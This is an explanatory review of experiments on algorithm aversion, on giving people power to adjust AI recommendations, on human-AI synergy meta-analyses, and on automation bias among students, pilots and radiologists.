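The right to adjust forecasts does not seem to work by calming a special fear of algorithms, because it raised uptake of a person's forecasts by a similar amount. In a supplementary study with about 2,000 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants an algorithm's forecasts and others the forecasts of an earlier participant with no expertise. They described both sources as off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting participants shift the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised uptake from 46% to 69% for the algorithm and from 21% to 41% for the person, and the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant.

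The power to adjust a recommendation makes people more willing to commit to any source they expect to make mistakes, so it is not specifically a cure for algorithm aversion. When the algorithm and the human had the same stated error, people were far more willing to use the algorithm, with or without the right to adjust, which looks more like algorithm appreciation.

### Replications

Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, ran a similar experiment with 157 students at a German university, who forecast the price of an invented share over ten periods. The price depended on four factors and random noise. Participants saw the factors before each forecast, and the algorithm used the same factors, combining them as well as possible. Only 44% of participants chose the algorithm when they had to take its forecasts unchanged, compared with 69% when they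 could shift each forecast by up to €5, on a share worth about €100.

Higher uptake can account for the whole gain in accuracy in this experiment. Students who used the algorithm unchanged had an average error of €13.40, and those who used it with the right to adjust had an error of €13.52, so the adjustments, which averaged €2.11, did not visibly improve accuracy. Yet the average error of the whole group, including those who refused the algorithm, was €16.18 without the right to adjust and €15.14 with it. If the right had raised uptake from 44% to 69% without changing the average error among those who used the algorithm or among those who refused it, the group's error would have fallen to about €14.93, slightly below the actual figure.

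The 2025 study *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* had 280 people recruited online do another task, predicting how many bikes would be rented in a given hour from the weather, the time and the type of day. Hourly rentals ranged up to 1,000 and averaged 190, and the model was off by about 80. When people could shift the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% of those who had to take it unchanged or not at all.

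The same study tested whether people would accept a model more readily if they could see how it worked. Half the participants saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the prediction. Among participants who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who had seen the graphs used it, compared with 60.2% of those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors were also slightly lower with the graphs, but not significantly. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. According to the paper, detecting an effect on accuracy as small as the one observed would have required 1,289 participants. People also saw the graphs before they knew they would have to decide whether to use the model, so they may not have studied them closely.

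The bike study seems to contradict Study 3, because free adjustment did no worse than bounded adjustment and if anything did better, with an average error of 100 bikes compared with 109.5. But everyone with free adjustment saw the model's prediction each time, while the bounded group included the 26% who had refused the model and were forecasting without it. In the second round of Study 3, people in both groups could refuse the model, and the limit helped. A limit can keep users close to a good model only if they look at its forecasts.

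The bike study also found that 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and that all but one of these had access to its predictions. The researchers take this as a sign that people can spot and correct a model's weaknesses, but the evidence is weak. About 165 people could change the model's predictions, and roughly four in ten of them beat it. Chance alone would produce many such cases, because someone making small random changes would sometimes beat the model too. On average, people who could adjust the predictions freely did worse than the model, with an error of 100 compared with about 80.

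Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, repeated the comparison with paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Their results only partly confirmed that letting people change a model's predictions reduces aversion, and they warn that such studies are difficult to replicate with online workers. This is a reason not to assume the effect holds in every population, though the bike study found it clearly on Prolific, and Studies 2 and 3 used Mechanical Turk.

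| Experiment | Uptake without adjustment | Uptake with bounded adjustment | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 1 | 32% | 73–76% | 41–44 |
| Study 2 | 47% | 68–71% | 21–24 |
| Supplementary study, algorithm | 46% | 69% | 23 |
| Supplementary study, human forecaster | 21% | 41% | 20 |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | 44% | 69% | 25 |
| *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* | 51% | 74% | 23 |

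The best-known figures, from Study 1, show the largest increase in people choosing to use the algorithm. The increase in the other experiments was 20 to 25 percentage points, which is a safer guide to the effect of a similar arrangement. Between a quarter and a third of people refused to use the algorithm even when they could adjust it.

None of these participants forecast for a living. Dietvorst and colleagues wrote that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative, but the replications again relied on students and online workers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) offers some indirect evidence about people with relevant training. Cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public identified aircraft with an AI's help, and the cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did (44.4% and 45.1%). But neither that study nor Logg and colleagues'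 test of national security professionals varied how much control people had, so it remains unclear whether the right to adjust a recommendation would affect professionals as it does students.

### Control over the model

Researchers distinguish process control, a say in how the model works, from outcome control, the right to change its results. Process control is attractive to a company that worries about bad overrides because it doesn't let users change individual forecasts.

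Gubaydullina and colleagues gave a third group of students process control. Those who took the algorithm could choose, once, how much weight it gave to market sentiment, one of the four factors behind the share price. In this group, 58% took the algorithm, which was not significantly more than the 44% among students with no control (p = 0.144). The difference between 58% and the 69% for outcome control could also easily be chance, so an experiment of this size can't show which kind of control works better, although the researchers conclude that people want the final say over the result. The students also knew that sentiment affected the price less than the other factors did, so choosing its weight was a weak form of control.

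*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) separates two kinds of process control. Aversion fell when people could choose the training algorithm, the procedure that builds the model from data, but not when they could change which facts the model used. People who had both process and outcome control were no more willing to use the model than people who had only one. This fits Study 2, where allowing larger adjustments did not detectably raise uptake.

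Process control may also reduce later adjustments to forecasts. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites earlier research in which people who could choose and configure a forecasting model were more satisfied and made fewer adjustments afterwards. They did not always pick the best model, but they often avoided the worst ones. If the same is true in workplaces, people who have a say in choosing the model could make fewer of the adjustments that make forecasts worse.

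Gubaydullina and colleagues suggested that future studies give users only an illusion of control, which would not affect the algorithm's accuracy. Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026) in effect did this in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*. They asked 181 people to play a team leader and rate how well three fictional applicants suited a job. Participants rated each applicant, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI, and then gave any final rating they liked. One group could first tell the system what to prioritise, such as work experience or communication skills. These settings did nothing, because the researchers had written all the recommendations in advance.

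People who had used the settings moved 30% of the way from their first rating toward the recommendation, compared with 6% for people without them. This difference narrowly missed the significance threshold, which was strict because the study made several comparisons (p = 0.023, against a required 0.0125). Another group, which had no settings but read that an experienced colleague had checked the recommendations, moved 33% of the way, and its difference from the 6% group met the threshold (p = 0.011). The exact percentages mean little, because each person rated only three applicants and people varied widely. But every participant could already ignore the recommendation, so the study suggests that people with override power may still want another reason to take the advice seriously.

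### Why would two percentiles be enough?

Dietvorst and colleagues started from the idea that people reject algorithms because they can't tolerate errors they know will come. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn had argued in 1986 that people expect algorithms to err but think humans capable of perfection. On this view, people would be more willing to use an imperfect model if they could override it when they think it is wrong.

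But if people wanted to correct the model's errors, they should have cared how much they could change its forecasts. Even if someone in Study 2 moved every forecast in the right direction by the full 2 percentiles, the average error would fall only from 17.5 to 15.5. Their bonus would usually stay the same, because any average error between 15 and 20 earned the same amount. Yet letting people make these small changes raised uptake by about 21 percentage points. The researchers infer that people want some control over the outcome and don't much mind how little.

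The experimental design leaves room for other explanations. Each participant saw only one limit, so people offered 2 percentiles may not have noticed how little that was compared with 10. If people had to choose between the two limits, they might well prefer the looser one. Dietvorst and colleagues add that they tested no limits below 2 percentiles or above 10, and that uptake might change outside that range.

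The wording of the options may also have mattered. In Study 1, people who couldn't adjust the model's estimates were offered the option to "use only" those estimates, while people who could adjust them were offered the option to use them, "adjusting them up to 10 percentiles if need be". A reader could take the second wording as a hint that the estimates would need adjusting and that they would be able to tell when.

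Some participants may have preferred an adjustable model because they wanted their work to count. Those who chose the fixed model in Studies 1 and 2 still had to make 20 forecasts that had no effect, while even a small right to adjust gave those forecasts a purpose. In Study 3, participants who could not adjust the model's forecasts only looked at them, so boredom could explain part of their lower satisfaction.

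A colleague's check gave users no control in the hiring experiment by Zysk and colleagues, yet it increased reliance at least as much as the settings did. People may want assurance that somebody will catch a bad recommendation, even if that person is a colleague. Either this or a wish for control would explain why people are also more willing to use another person's forecasts when they can adjust them.

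Whatever their motive, a person's decision to use an adjustable model is weak evidence of whether they will correct it well. A tight limit on adjustments seems to persuade as many people to use the model as a loose one, and it leaves them less room to make the forecasts worse. That suits a company with a good model and staff who have no information beyond what the model uses. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that tight limits may not be worthwhile when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks. For example, a teacher who knows that a student was ill on the day of the test can do very little to correct the forecast if the limit is 2 percentiles.

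## Are decisions better when people can change the recommendation?

Letting people change an AI advisor's recommendations makes them more likely to use it, but their changes can improve or worsen their decisions. Most experiments on uptake do not separate these two effects.

### Full delegation and free adjustment

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) isolated the second effect by giving everyone a recommendation. The 292 participants, most of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted the maths percentiles of 20 American high-school students from the same nine facts that Dietvorst and colleagues had used. Before each block of five students, participants chose whether their recommendations would come from a statistical model or from another person who had done the task earlier. The recommendation automatically became the forecast for 108 randomly chosen participants, while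 the other 184 could change it to any number.

The researchers told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and picked human recommendations within 2 percentiles of the model's. The choice of source therefore made almost no difference to accuracy, so any accuracy gap between the two groups had to come from people's changes to the recommendations.

| Outcome | Full delegation | Free adjustment | p-value |
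|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over the person | 66% | 73% | 0.01 |
| Confidence in the submitted forecasts, out of 100 | 41 | 48 | 0.008 |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 | 0.04 |

People who could adjust the recommendations were more confident in their forecasts, but those forecasts were about 3% worse. That difference alone would be weak evidence that adjustment reduces accuracy, but free adjustment had also increased errors on the same task in Dietvorst and colleagues' Study 3, which likewise assigned people at random and required them to use the model.

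The first row measures people's preference between the model and another person, since everyone had to receive a recommendation. Being allowed to adjust the recommendation somewhat increased their preference for the model, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues had found that it raised willingness to use either source by about the same amount. In the Swiss comparison, people in the adjustment group knew that they had only a 60% chance of getting the source they asked for, so their choice mattered less. The study included this lottery to check whether people are better at correcting a source they prefer, and found no sign that they are.

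Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, even though the recommended number was already filled in and accepting it took no effort. The average change was 6.9 percentiles, counting unchanged recommendations as zero.

When people changed a recommendation, they moved it about 0.9 percentiles further if it came from a person than if it came from the model. Sele and Chugunova call this automation bias, which seems too strong. The two sources were equally accurate, and changes made the forecasts worse on average, so smaller changes to the model's recommendations don't clearly show that people failed to check them. Forecasts that started from the model's recommendation were slightly less accurate than those that started from a person's (18.3 compared with 17.7), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

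### Large errors

Sele and Chugunova found that participants did not change the worst recommendations more often, or by more, than the others. If they had caught the worst mistakes, a small average loss might have been acceptable. Participants changed 60% of the quarter of recommendations furthest from the truth, all of which were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the more accurate ones. When they made a change, they moved the bad recommendations by 9.6 percentiles and the better ones by 11.3. The researchers conclude that human monitors fail as an "emergency brake".

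However, these monitors were poorly placed to catch the model's errors, because they saw the same nine facts as the model and never learned whether a forecast had been right. For example, the model might predict the 75th percentile for a student with well-off parents, high ambitions and friends who are all going to college, when the student actually scored at the 40th. The profile contains nothing that either the model or the monitor could have used to predict the lower score.

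If a model already uses everything the facts reveal about a student's score, its remaining errors can't be predicted from those facts. A monitor may sense that some students are harder to predict than others but can't know whether to move the forecast up or down. The best policy is then to change nothing, and a monitor who makes changes will alter good forecasts as often as bad ones. The model in this task was probably not quite that good, since it was a simple linear regression, as *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* notes. But without feedback, participants had little chance of finding the patterns it had missed.

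On this account we would expect equal rates of intervention, but the actual gap was four points in the wrong direction. That gap is weak evidence because everyone saw the same 20 students, and the large errors came from only about five of them. The statistical tests allow for differences between participants but not for anything unusual about those five profiles. Participants also tended to leave very high and very low recommendations alone, which would produce such a gap if several of the five students had recommendations like that.

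The experiment is good evidence that people with no extra information or feedback will not catch an advisor's large errors. It doesn't show how an admissions officer who can phone the student's school would do. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that accuracy may depend on the monitors' expertise and information, though they suspect experts might have done worse, because experts tend to rely on advice less.

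The participants thought a human should usually stay involved when algorithms make important decisions. When asked how often, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they gave an average answer of 75, and over 30% answered 100.

### When is some lost accuracy worth it?

In the Swiss experiment, nobody could choose to forecast without the advisor, so letting people adjust its forecasts could not improve accuracy by getting more people to use it. Where people do have that choice, the harm from their changes has to be weighed against the benefit of more people using the advisor.

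Let u<sub>0</sub> be uptake when people must take the recommendation unchanged, and u<sub>1</sub> uptake when they may change it. Let e<sub>A</sub> be the advisor's average error, e<sub>H</sub> the average error of people forecasting alone, and d the error that users add to the advisor's forecasts by changing them. If their changes help, d is negative. Without override power, the average error across the whole group is

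$$u_0 e_A + (1-u_0)\,e_H$$

and with it the average error is

$$u_1 (e_A + d) + (1-u_1)\,e_H$$

Subtracting the second from the first shows that override power reduces the average error if

$$(u_1-u_0)(e_H-e_A) > u_1 d$$

The left side is the gain from people who would otherwise have forecast alone. The right side is the cost of the changes, and it applies to all users, including those who would have been content to take the recommendation as it was. Dividing by u<sub>1</sub> gives the largest d that the arrangement can bear:

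$$d < \left(1-\frac{u_0}{u_1}\right)(e_H-e_A)$$

We can estimate the limit on d using the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. In Study 2, 47% of people chose to use the model when they couldn't adjust it, and 70% did when they could. In the second round of Study 3, the average error was 18.2 percentiles for people who used the model unchanged and 24.5 for those who forecast alone. With these numbers, the gain from extra uptake is 0.23 × 6.3, or about 1.45 percentiles, and d has to stay below about 2.1.

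Free adjustment added about 2.05 percentiles in that round, which offsets nearly all of the gain. Bounded adjustment added nothing, so the full gain of 1.45 would remain.

These figures are only illustrative. They combine two studies, and people in the second round of Study 3 chose their own method, so the groups may differ in skill or effort. The 70% uptake was for adjustments of at most 10 percentiles, and free adjustment might not have attracted the same share. The 24.5 figure comes from a minority who chose their own forecasts after seeing their results. The calculation depends on the error of a different group, those who would use the model only if they could adjust it, and they might be better forecasters. If their error were only 4 percentiles above the model's, the limit on d would fall to 1.3, and free adjustment would do more harm than good.

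The harm from free adjustment may be smaller than 2.05, however. In the Swiss experiment, which used the same task and assigned people at random, it was only 0.6.

Two other experiments, the bike-rental study and the share-price experiment by Gubaydullina and colleagues, allow a similar calculation without combining data from different studies. In the bike-rental study, people who had to take the model unchanged or refuse it were off by 128.3 bikes on average. Since 51% of them used the model, which was off by about 80, the rest must have been off by about 179 on average.

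| Experiment | Adjustment | Extra error at which the gain disappears | Extra error that users added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, test scores | Free | 2.07 percentiles | 2.05 percentiles |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, test scores | Bounded | 2.07 percentiles | None |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues, share price | Bounded | €1.80 | €0.12 |
| *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, bike rentals | Bounded | 30 bikes | 5 bikes |

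The last two rows assume that people who refused the model made equally accurate forecasts whether or not they had been offered the right to adjust it. The bike figures also use the model's stated average error, which may differ from its error on the hours that participants saw. Still, bounded adjustment performs much better in all three experiments, and moderate errors in the inputs would not reverse that result.

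The margin shrinks quickly when most people would use the advisor anyway. Suppose 85% of a company's staff would use the recommendations even if they couldn't change them, and letting them make changes would raise the share to 90%. With the same forecasting errors as before, d would have to stay below 0.35 percentiles, so even the modest damage in the Swiss experiment would be too much. The case for letting people adjust a good model to win them over is therefore strongest where they would otherwise reject it, and weak where they already rely on it.

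### When people have to use the advisor

If an employer can make everyone use the advisor, u<sub>0</sub> and u<sub>1</sub> are both 1. There is no uptake left to gain, and the condition becomes simply

$$d < 0$$

In other words, override power improves accuracy only if people's changes make the recommendations better.

Free adjustment failed this test in both the Swiss experiment and Study 3, though people had no private information in either.

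With the same test-score figures, the formula gives an average error of 21.5 percentiles whether people can only take or leave the model's forecast or can adjust it freely. The error is 20.1 with bounded adjustment and 18.2 if everyone must use the model unchanged. An employer who cared only about accuracy, and whose staff had no relevant information that the model lacked, would do best to impose that last requirement. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that forcing an imperfect algorithm on employees may make them dissatisfied or lead them to push for a change. The formula omits this risk. It also treats ten errors of 3 percentiles as equal to one of 30, which is wrong wherever a rare large error does far more harm than many small ones.

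In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that the AI was 85% accurate. The experimental treatment made them follow it 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points to 78.2%. These figures imply that the answers they substituted for the AI's were right only about 25% of the time, since 4.5 × (0.85 − 0.25) = 2.7. This estimate is rough because it divides one uncertain number by another and assumes that the AI was as accurate in those cases as in the rest. But even if the substituted answers were right 50% of the time, participants would have done better to follow the AI.

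When people are better at a task than the AI, relying more on its recommendations makes their decisions worse unless they correct its errors. Research on a wider range of tasks than forecasting test scores is needed to show whether people manage this.

### Pooled results from 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so nearly all of this evidence is about people who could override the AI.

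The researchers distinguish augmentation, where a person with the AI does better than the person alone, from synergy, where the person with the AI does better than either alone. They expressed both as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. This measure lets researchers combine results from tasks with different scoring systems. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

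| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People therefore did better with the AI than without it, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone. The reversal in the last two rows matters most for override power. The combination beat both when the person was better than the AI, but when the AI was better, giving a person the final say produced worse results than the AI alone, which is what a positive d means when use is compulsory.

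Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface and participant pool, and an equally accurate AI, for different tasks. Some participants also saw descriptions of how accurate the AI was on the type of case they were judging.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

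A little arithmetic shows how different these two results are. If someone follows the AI in a randomly chosen fraction f of the cases where they disagree, their expected accuracy is

$$\text{person alone} + f \times (\text{AI alone} - \text{person alone})$$

For the hotel reviews, this is 55 + 18f, which equals 69 when f is 0.78. A user who followed the AI in a random 78% of disagreements would have matched the participants, so the hotel result is no evidence that people could tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice. For the birds, the formula gives at most 81%. Participants reached 90%, so they must often have been right about when to follow the AI.

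Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This is plausible, since someone who knows birds can see when the AI has misidentified one in a picture, but someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for checking the AI's answer. The pooled data can't establish this, though, because nobody randomly assigned people to be better or worse than the AI. The tasks where people do better may also be ones where the AI's mistakes are easier to see, or where people and the AI tend to fail on different cases.

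There was probably room for improvement on both tasks. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, either the person or the AI would have been right about 95% of the time for the birds and 88% for the reviews. People classifying birds closed most of the gap between their own 81% accuracy and that ceiling, while people reading reviews did not reach the AI's 73%. By Hullman, Kale and Hartline's reasoning, though, such a ceiling may be unreachable if nothing in the review shows whether the person or the AI is right.

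Synergy also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. It was clearly negative (−0.27) when people chose among fixed options and slightly positive (0.19) when they created something, such as a text or an image. The positive result came from only 34 effect sizes and could be chance. Neither explanations of the AI's recommendation nor displays of its confidence made a detectable difference.

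These averages generalise less well than their narrow intervals suggest. About 98% of the variation in the synergy results came from real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error, so −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular workplace. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. The augmentation figure of 0.64 is probably too high, because tests showed signs that researchers had published favourable results more often. The same tests found no such signs for synergy.

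The meta-analysis also compares arrangements that differ in more than override power. An AI working alone has no user at all, so the averages don't show what the same users would have done if they couldn't change its answers. The meta-analysis makes the right comparison for a manager deciding whether to let the AI decide alone. The randomised experiments on adjustment, though far fewer, are more informative about how much freedom staff should have in using it.

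### Would feedback change the picture?

Most people who use an AI advisor do so for longer than one half-hour session, and some learn how their decisions turned out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They reviewed all 74 papers behind it and found that the typical experiment had one session, no practice, about 30 cases and no outcome feedback. Only ten of the papers included outcome feedback, and those ten supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

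Berger and colleagues then estimated synergy separately for experiments with and without feedback, averaging over many statistical models, some of which allow for publication bias.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Synergy (Hedges' g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
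| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The pattern makes sense because highlighting certain words in a review may make the AI's verdict look more convincing whether or not it is right, so without feedback the explanation mostly gives people a reason to agree. People who learn the right answer afterward can find out which highlighted words go with correct verdicts and use the highlighting as a clue to when the AI fails.

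But the intervals are wide, and both estimates for experiments with feedback are compatible with no synergy or with a loss. The evidence that feedback matters is weak across all the experiments. It is stronger among those with explanations, where the estimated difference is 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). In experiments without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

The evidence is also correlational. None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, so the experiments that provided it may have had better results for other reasons. According to the supplement, only four of the ten papers with feedback also tested explanations. One of these was the study by Bansal and colleagues, in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants on the law school questions. Synergy is easier to achieve in that setting, with or without feedback, because neither partner is much weaker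 than the other. Berger and colleagues checked for such confounds by adding the other study characteristics to the analysis one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same in all 12 models. With so few papers, these checks can't rule out a combination of characteristics as the cause.

Some direct evidence of learning comes from three datasets, found by Berger and colleagues, that recorded each decision in order. People learned over time to side with the AI when it was better than they were, but only when the task gave them informative signals. Most papers report only an average over the whole session, which may hide this kind of improvement, so the estimates for feedback could be too low.

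People also need feedback to learn, and in 94 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback, participants received it after every case. An admissions officer, by contrast, waits years to learn how a student did and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Berger and colleagues accept that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. The Swiss experiment withheld feedback because the right answer is often not immediately available in practice, so it may resemble many real jobs more closely than the experiments in which people learned. Feedback can also make people less likely to use an algorithm, as it did in the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion.

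Berger and colleagues also recorded how people received the AI's input. In 236 of the 370 effect sizes, people saw it while they were deciding, and in 114 they decided first and could then revise. Only two effect sizes involved a system that carried out its own solution unless a person vetoed it, so the pooled results provide almost no evidence about vetoes. All 370 came from laboratory or online studies rather than actual workplaces.

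### Newer meta-analyses

The 2024 analysis covered mostly traditional AI, such as image classifiers. In October 2026 the same team published a much larger analysis of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search the literature, read the papers and extract the numbers, and the agents will repeat the process as new studies appear. The first release covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

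| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Augmentation | 0.64 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy | −0.23 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |

The pattern is the same, and the possible improvement seen in the 2022 and 2023 studies has not led to synergy. People again gained more from the AI when it performed better than they did.

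The synergy estimate uses only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, because the rest lack a measurement of the AI working alone. Researchers who take that measurement may study different tasks from those who don't. Without eight unusual experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20 but remains statistically significant. The analysis includes speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, and it isn't restricted to people accepting or rejecting a recommendation, so it is less direct evidence about override power than its size suggests.

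The automated method adds some risk of error, but the limited checks were reassuring. An auditing agent built on a different company's model re-examined 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions made from titles and abstracts and 83% of those made from full texts, and found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues describe their own manual checks as small, and note that models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

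In the 2026 comparisons, combinations did better on both augmentation and synergy when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations were associated with greater augmentation, which the 2024 analysis had not found. The researchers treat these results as hypotheses because they tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that share one characteristic often share others. If the first result holds up, it would suggest dividing the work in advance instead of having a person review everything the AI recommends.

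Reviews of medical AI reach similar conclusions. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely do better than either alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently beat the model alone in the studies that tested both. It describes the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

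*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found more positive results, with most studies reporting benefits for human-AI teams. The difference may be largely due to what counts as a benefit. The review found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently, and a study can report success when a team beats the clinician alone, even if the AI alone would have done better than the team.

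People with an AI advisor may not even do better than people working alone. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared ways of checking whether published social science research can be reproduced. Teams that used AI as an assistant did better than teams led by the AI, but no better than teams that worked without it.

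## Why do people override the wrong recommendations?

In the Swiss forecasting experiment, people changed good recommendations about as often as bad ones, but they had no information showing which were bad. Missing information doesn't explain every such failure. In other experiments, people obeyed instructions that their own instruments contradicted, or gave too little weight to an AI that was more accurate than they were. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and some describe sensible responses to the task.

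### Omission and commission errors

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of omission, where a person misses what the machine failed to flag, and errors of commission, where a person follows its wrong instruction without checking or despite evidence against it.

The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in a flight-simulator study published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students each completed eight short simulated flights. Throughout each flight, they had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever the plane passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes, and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

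Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on six.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

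The 6.0 in the third row is the total minus the other figures. People without the aid received no instructions, so they couldn't make errors of commission.

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for people without it, and they followed 65% of its wrong instructions. They still did better overall, because the aid was usually right. But these two kinds of error cancelled more than half of what they gained from its correct announcements.

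On average, participants underestimated the aid's accuracy, so an exaggerated belief in it doesn't explain these errors. They thought that the aid announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when both figures were actually 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of omission (r = 0.44) and of commission (r = 0.66). This fits one of Skitka's explanations, that people make less effort when they share a task, even with a computer. However, participants answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been making excuses for their performance.

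In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs. Working in pairs made no detectable difference to either kind of error, and neither did telling participants that they must verify every instruction. Participants told to verify still obeyed an average of 3.3 of the six wrong instructions.

By the standard of Hullman and colleagues, these were real mistakes, since participants knew that the gauges and map were always right. But the participants were students earning course credit, and nothing bad happened if they pressed the wrong button. Professional pilots made similar errors in a more realistic simulator, according to Aviation Today (2000). When a display showed a false engine-fire message, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards the same pilots said that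 the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running, so they had made a mistake by their own standards.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Doctors reading medical images have no gauge that is always right, so it is harder to say when they should reject an AI's suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

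| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions seem to have misled radiologists at every level of experience, though they misled the very experienced ones much less. There were only five very experienced radiologists, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

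The radiologists also rejected good advice. The inexperienced ones departed from correct suggestions in about 20% of cases. They reached the correct rating after a wrong suggestion about as often, so they were accepting too much bad advice as well.

The drop in accuracy probably overstates the harm the AI did. The experiment compares cases with right and wrong suggestions, but nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so we don't know how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got wrong anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated and that the figures can't be applied directly to practice. Some of the radiologists' trust was also reasonable, because they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row and had no warning that the error rate would rise to 30%.

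*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did compare readings with and without AI, using nine readers and brain scans from 20 cases. In some cases, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these cases as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. The false alarms clearly changed the inexperienced readers' judgement, but each percentage rests on only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that experts are unaffected.

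### Where people look

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) traces much of automation bias to attention. It reviews experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little to notice when it fails. People become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention, as the joystick task did in Skitka's simulator. This happens to both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

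If this is right, many people who accept a wrong recommendation haven't taken in the evidence against it. The power to override can't help them, because they don't know they have a reason to use it.

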